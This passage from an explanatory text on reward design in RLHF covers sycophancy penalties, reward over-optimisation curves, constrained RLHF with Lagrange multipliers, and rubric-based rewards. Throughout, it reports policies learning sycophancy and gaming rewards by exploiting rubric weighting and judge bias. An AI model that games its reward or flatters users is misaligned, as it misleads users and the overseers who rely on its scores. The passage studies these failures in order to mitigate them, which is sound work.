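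The conditional reward is useful against sycophancy because sounding warm may be easier for a policy to learn than being accurate. In the earlier regression example, the warm response that agreed with the antibiotics user scored 1.0, and the curt correction scored 0.8. If warmth counts only when the response is accurate, the agreeing response loses 0.6 and falls to 0.4. A warm correction still scores 1.4, so the policy is still rewarded for kindness. The developer needs a reliable accuracy score to do this, so it won't work for the quarrel with the pharmacist.

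### Over-optimisation

Even well-chosen weights may stop working as training continues. A reward can keep rising while the quality it is supposed to measure falls, which researchers call over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues measured this using a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement. They used the gold model to label 100,000 comparisons and trained proxy reward models on those labels, then optimised policies against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

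The gold score first rose and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the curves fitted

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ measures the initial benefit and $\beta$ measures how quickly it is lost. This $\beta$ is not the optimisation strength used earlier. For best-of-N selection, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. Larger proxy models generally had smaller values of $\beta$, and more data also helped. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty did no better than stopping training early. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that later work found the same rise and fall in methods without a separate reward model.

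An imperfect reward doesn't always produce this curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that overstates the true reward by a constant. This proxy ranks every response correctly, so best-of-N selection can't make the true reward fall. Under Gao and colleagues' formula, independent, normally distributed errors don't make it fall either; they just make optimisation less effective. The true reward falls only if the errors grow in the responses that optimisation favours.

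Applying these curves to sycophancy raises another problem, because the gold model came from InstructGPT and had itself learned from human choices. If it had learned people's preference for agreement, the gold score would have risen as the policy became more sycophantic. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up does not capture the difference between what people choose and what they intend. Their measure of over-optimisation therefore leaves out sycophancy that raters reward from the start.

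### Caps and floors

If a component is useful only up to a point, the developer can try to stop there. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, call the value beyond which more of a reward makes quality worse its proxy point. They train the policy to satisfy a constraint on each component instead of always maximising the sum:

$$\max_{\pi}\; v_0(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad v_i(\pi) \ge \theta_i \;\text{ for each component } i$$

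Here $v_0$ is the average of the main objective, $v_i$ the average of component $i$, and $\theta_i$ its threshold. Each constraint gets a weight $\mu_i$, called a Lagrange multiplier, which training adjusts along with the policy. With a step size of $\eta$, the basic update is

$$\mu_i \leftarrow \max\{0,\; \mu_i + \eta\,(\theta_i - v_i)\}$$

The weight rises while the component is below its threshold and falls once it is above. For a cap, the difference is reversed.

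Suppose a developer wants the policy to agree with mistaken users at most 40% of the time. In the earlier antibiotics example, training without a penalty raised agreement from 40% to 83% at the higher optimisation strength. She starts with no penalty and uses a step size of 0.5. The table assumes that she fully retrains the policy after each update.

| Update | Penalty on agreement | Agreement with the mistaken user |
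|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 83% |
| 1 | 0.22 | 68% |
| 2 | 0.35 | 55% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 47% |
| Eventually | 0.50 | 40% |

The penalty settles at the minimal value that Shapira and colleagues calculate, without the developer having to know the reward gap or the scale of either score. She still has to choose the cap, identify mistaken users and measure agreement accurately. She could also add a floor on agreement with users who are right, to keep the policy from contradicting everyone.

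Moskovitz and colleagues tested constraints on GPT-2, a small older model, which had to write the next line of everyday conversations. One reward component compared the wording of the model's line with a reference line, and the other compared the intent. The researchers used the average of several other automatic measures of text quality as the true standard. That average rose and then fell as either component increased. The best pair of thresholds differed from the two they found by optimising each component alone, because the components were correlated. A developer who tuned limits for warmth and agreement separately could also miss the best pair.

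Two versions of the method beat a fixed weighted sum. Both kept the policy close to the original model. One required each component to reach its proxy point, and the other required it to stay there. The second did slightly better and remained more stable than the fixed sum when the researchers trained for three times as long. Thresholds 10% higher or lower gave worse results.

A third version, which maximised the components while capping each one, did less well, probably because training was unstable. This is only weak evidence against capping sycophancy, because that version rewarded and capped the same quantities, whereas a sycophancy cap would limit one quantity while training maximised others.

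All these versions need some access to the true standard to find the thresholds. Moskovitz and colleagues searched for them in a single training run, but still had to query the standard during it. The theory is also incomplete. Ordinary updates guarantee only that the average of the policies over training approaches a solution, so the policy itself may keep swinging between too much agreement and too little. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) addresses this problem for rewards that combine ordinary weighted goals with constrained ones.

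The method depends on adjusting the multipliers during training, because a penalty with a fixed multiplier is just another weighted term in a sum. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives its reward from constraints but keeps the multipliers fixed, and acknowledges that it therefore does not solve a constrained problem.

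### Whether more components delay the decline

Several experiments in 2026 found the same rise and fall with rubric rewards, in which a judge model scores each criterion, although a detailed rubric might be harder to exploit than one overall score. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that over-optimisation depends mainly on how accurately the reward ranks the best responses, and proposes rubrics to improve that ranking.

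*Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained a policy on medical questions and tested it on harder ones from a different benchmark. The rubric score and a separate gold score rose together until about step 240, when the gold score peaked at 31.2%. The gold score then fell, leaving the policy worse at step 600 than at step 240, while the rubric score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

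One cause is the kind of behaviour rubrics reward. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classified nearly 13,000 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded a response for containing something, while only 8.6% depended on verified correctness or on leaving something out. After training, the share of criteria that policies met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second. Not endorsing a false belief belongs to the second kind. A response could earn credit for telling the antibiotics user to rest, drink fluids and see a doctor if her fever persists, while still approving of the tablets.

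The weighted sum makes this trade possible. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found that policies learned to make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting several easier ones. Their answers covered more of the required content but were less appropriate than the untrained model's, as judged by physicians' criteria that were not used in training. The paper's method, ProRubric, groups criteria that must all be satisfied. For the antibiotics user, such a group might require a response to correct her before it earns credit for advice about rest. In medicine and dialogue, changing only how the criteria were combined was enough to alter the decline. In science, the wording of the criteria also mattered.

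Better combination rules can't correct a judge that scores the criteria wrongly. *MetaRubric* (2026) reports that a judge sometimes gave a high score for information that was entirely missing from the response. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on health questions with such judges, the training reward rose while scores from a stronger panel fell. To fix this, they subtract the credit given for missing content.

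Errors are especially damaging when one judge scores every component. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as the true reward plus a joint bias and random noise, and lists sycophancy among the sources of bias. Suppose each of $k$ criteria has an independent error with standard deviation $\sigma_e$, and all of them share an error with standard deviation $\sigma_b$. The error in their average has variance

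$$\sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{k}$$

With $\sigma_e = 0.3$ and $\sigma_b = 0.1$, going from one criterion to 20 reduces the standard deviation of the error from 0.32 to 0.12. Adding more criteria cannot reduce it below 0.1. If the judge treats the claim that antibiotics cure colds as true, it will score the agreeing response too high on accuracy and helpfulness and too low on sycophancy. The three scores will seem to confirm each other, and optimisation will favour responses that benefit from their shared error.

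*Rubric Dropout* leaves out a random subset of the criteria at each training step to limit exploitation. This should make it harder for a policy to rely on one badly worded criterion, but a bias that affects all the criteria would remain. *STAR-GRPO* (2026) instead adjusts how much the judge's score influences training. Its policy scored lower than ordinary GRPO's on the training rubric (0.549 against 0.564) but higher with an independent judge (0.317 against 0.271), so a developer who looked only at the training reward would have chosen the ordinary GRPO policy.

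Developers can also use an independent judge to decide when to stop training. In the medical experiment, the gold score would have shown that step 240 was the time to stop. Both the judge's criteria and whoever runs it have to be independent of the training process. OpenAI's A/B test took place outside training, but like the new reward signal, it measured users' approval.
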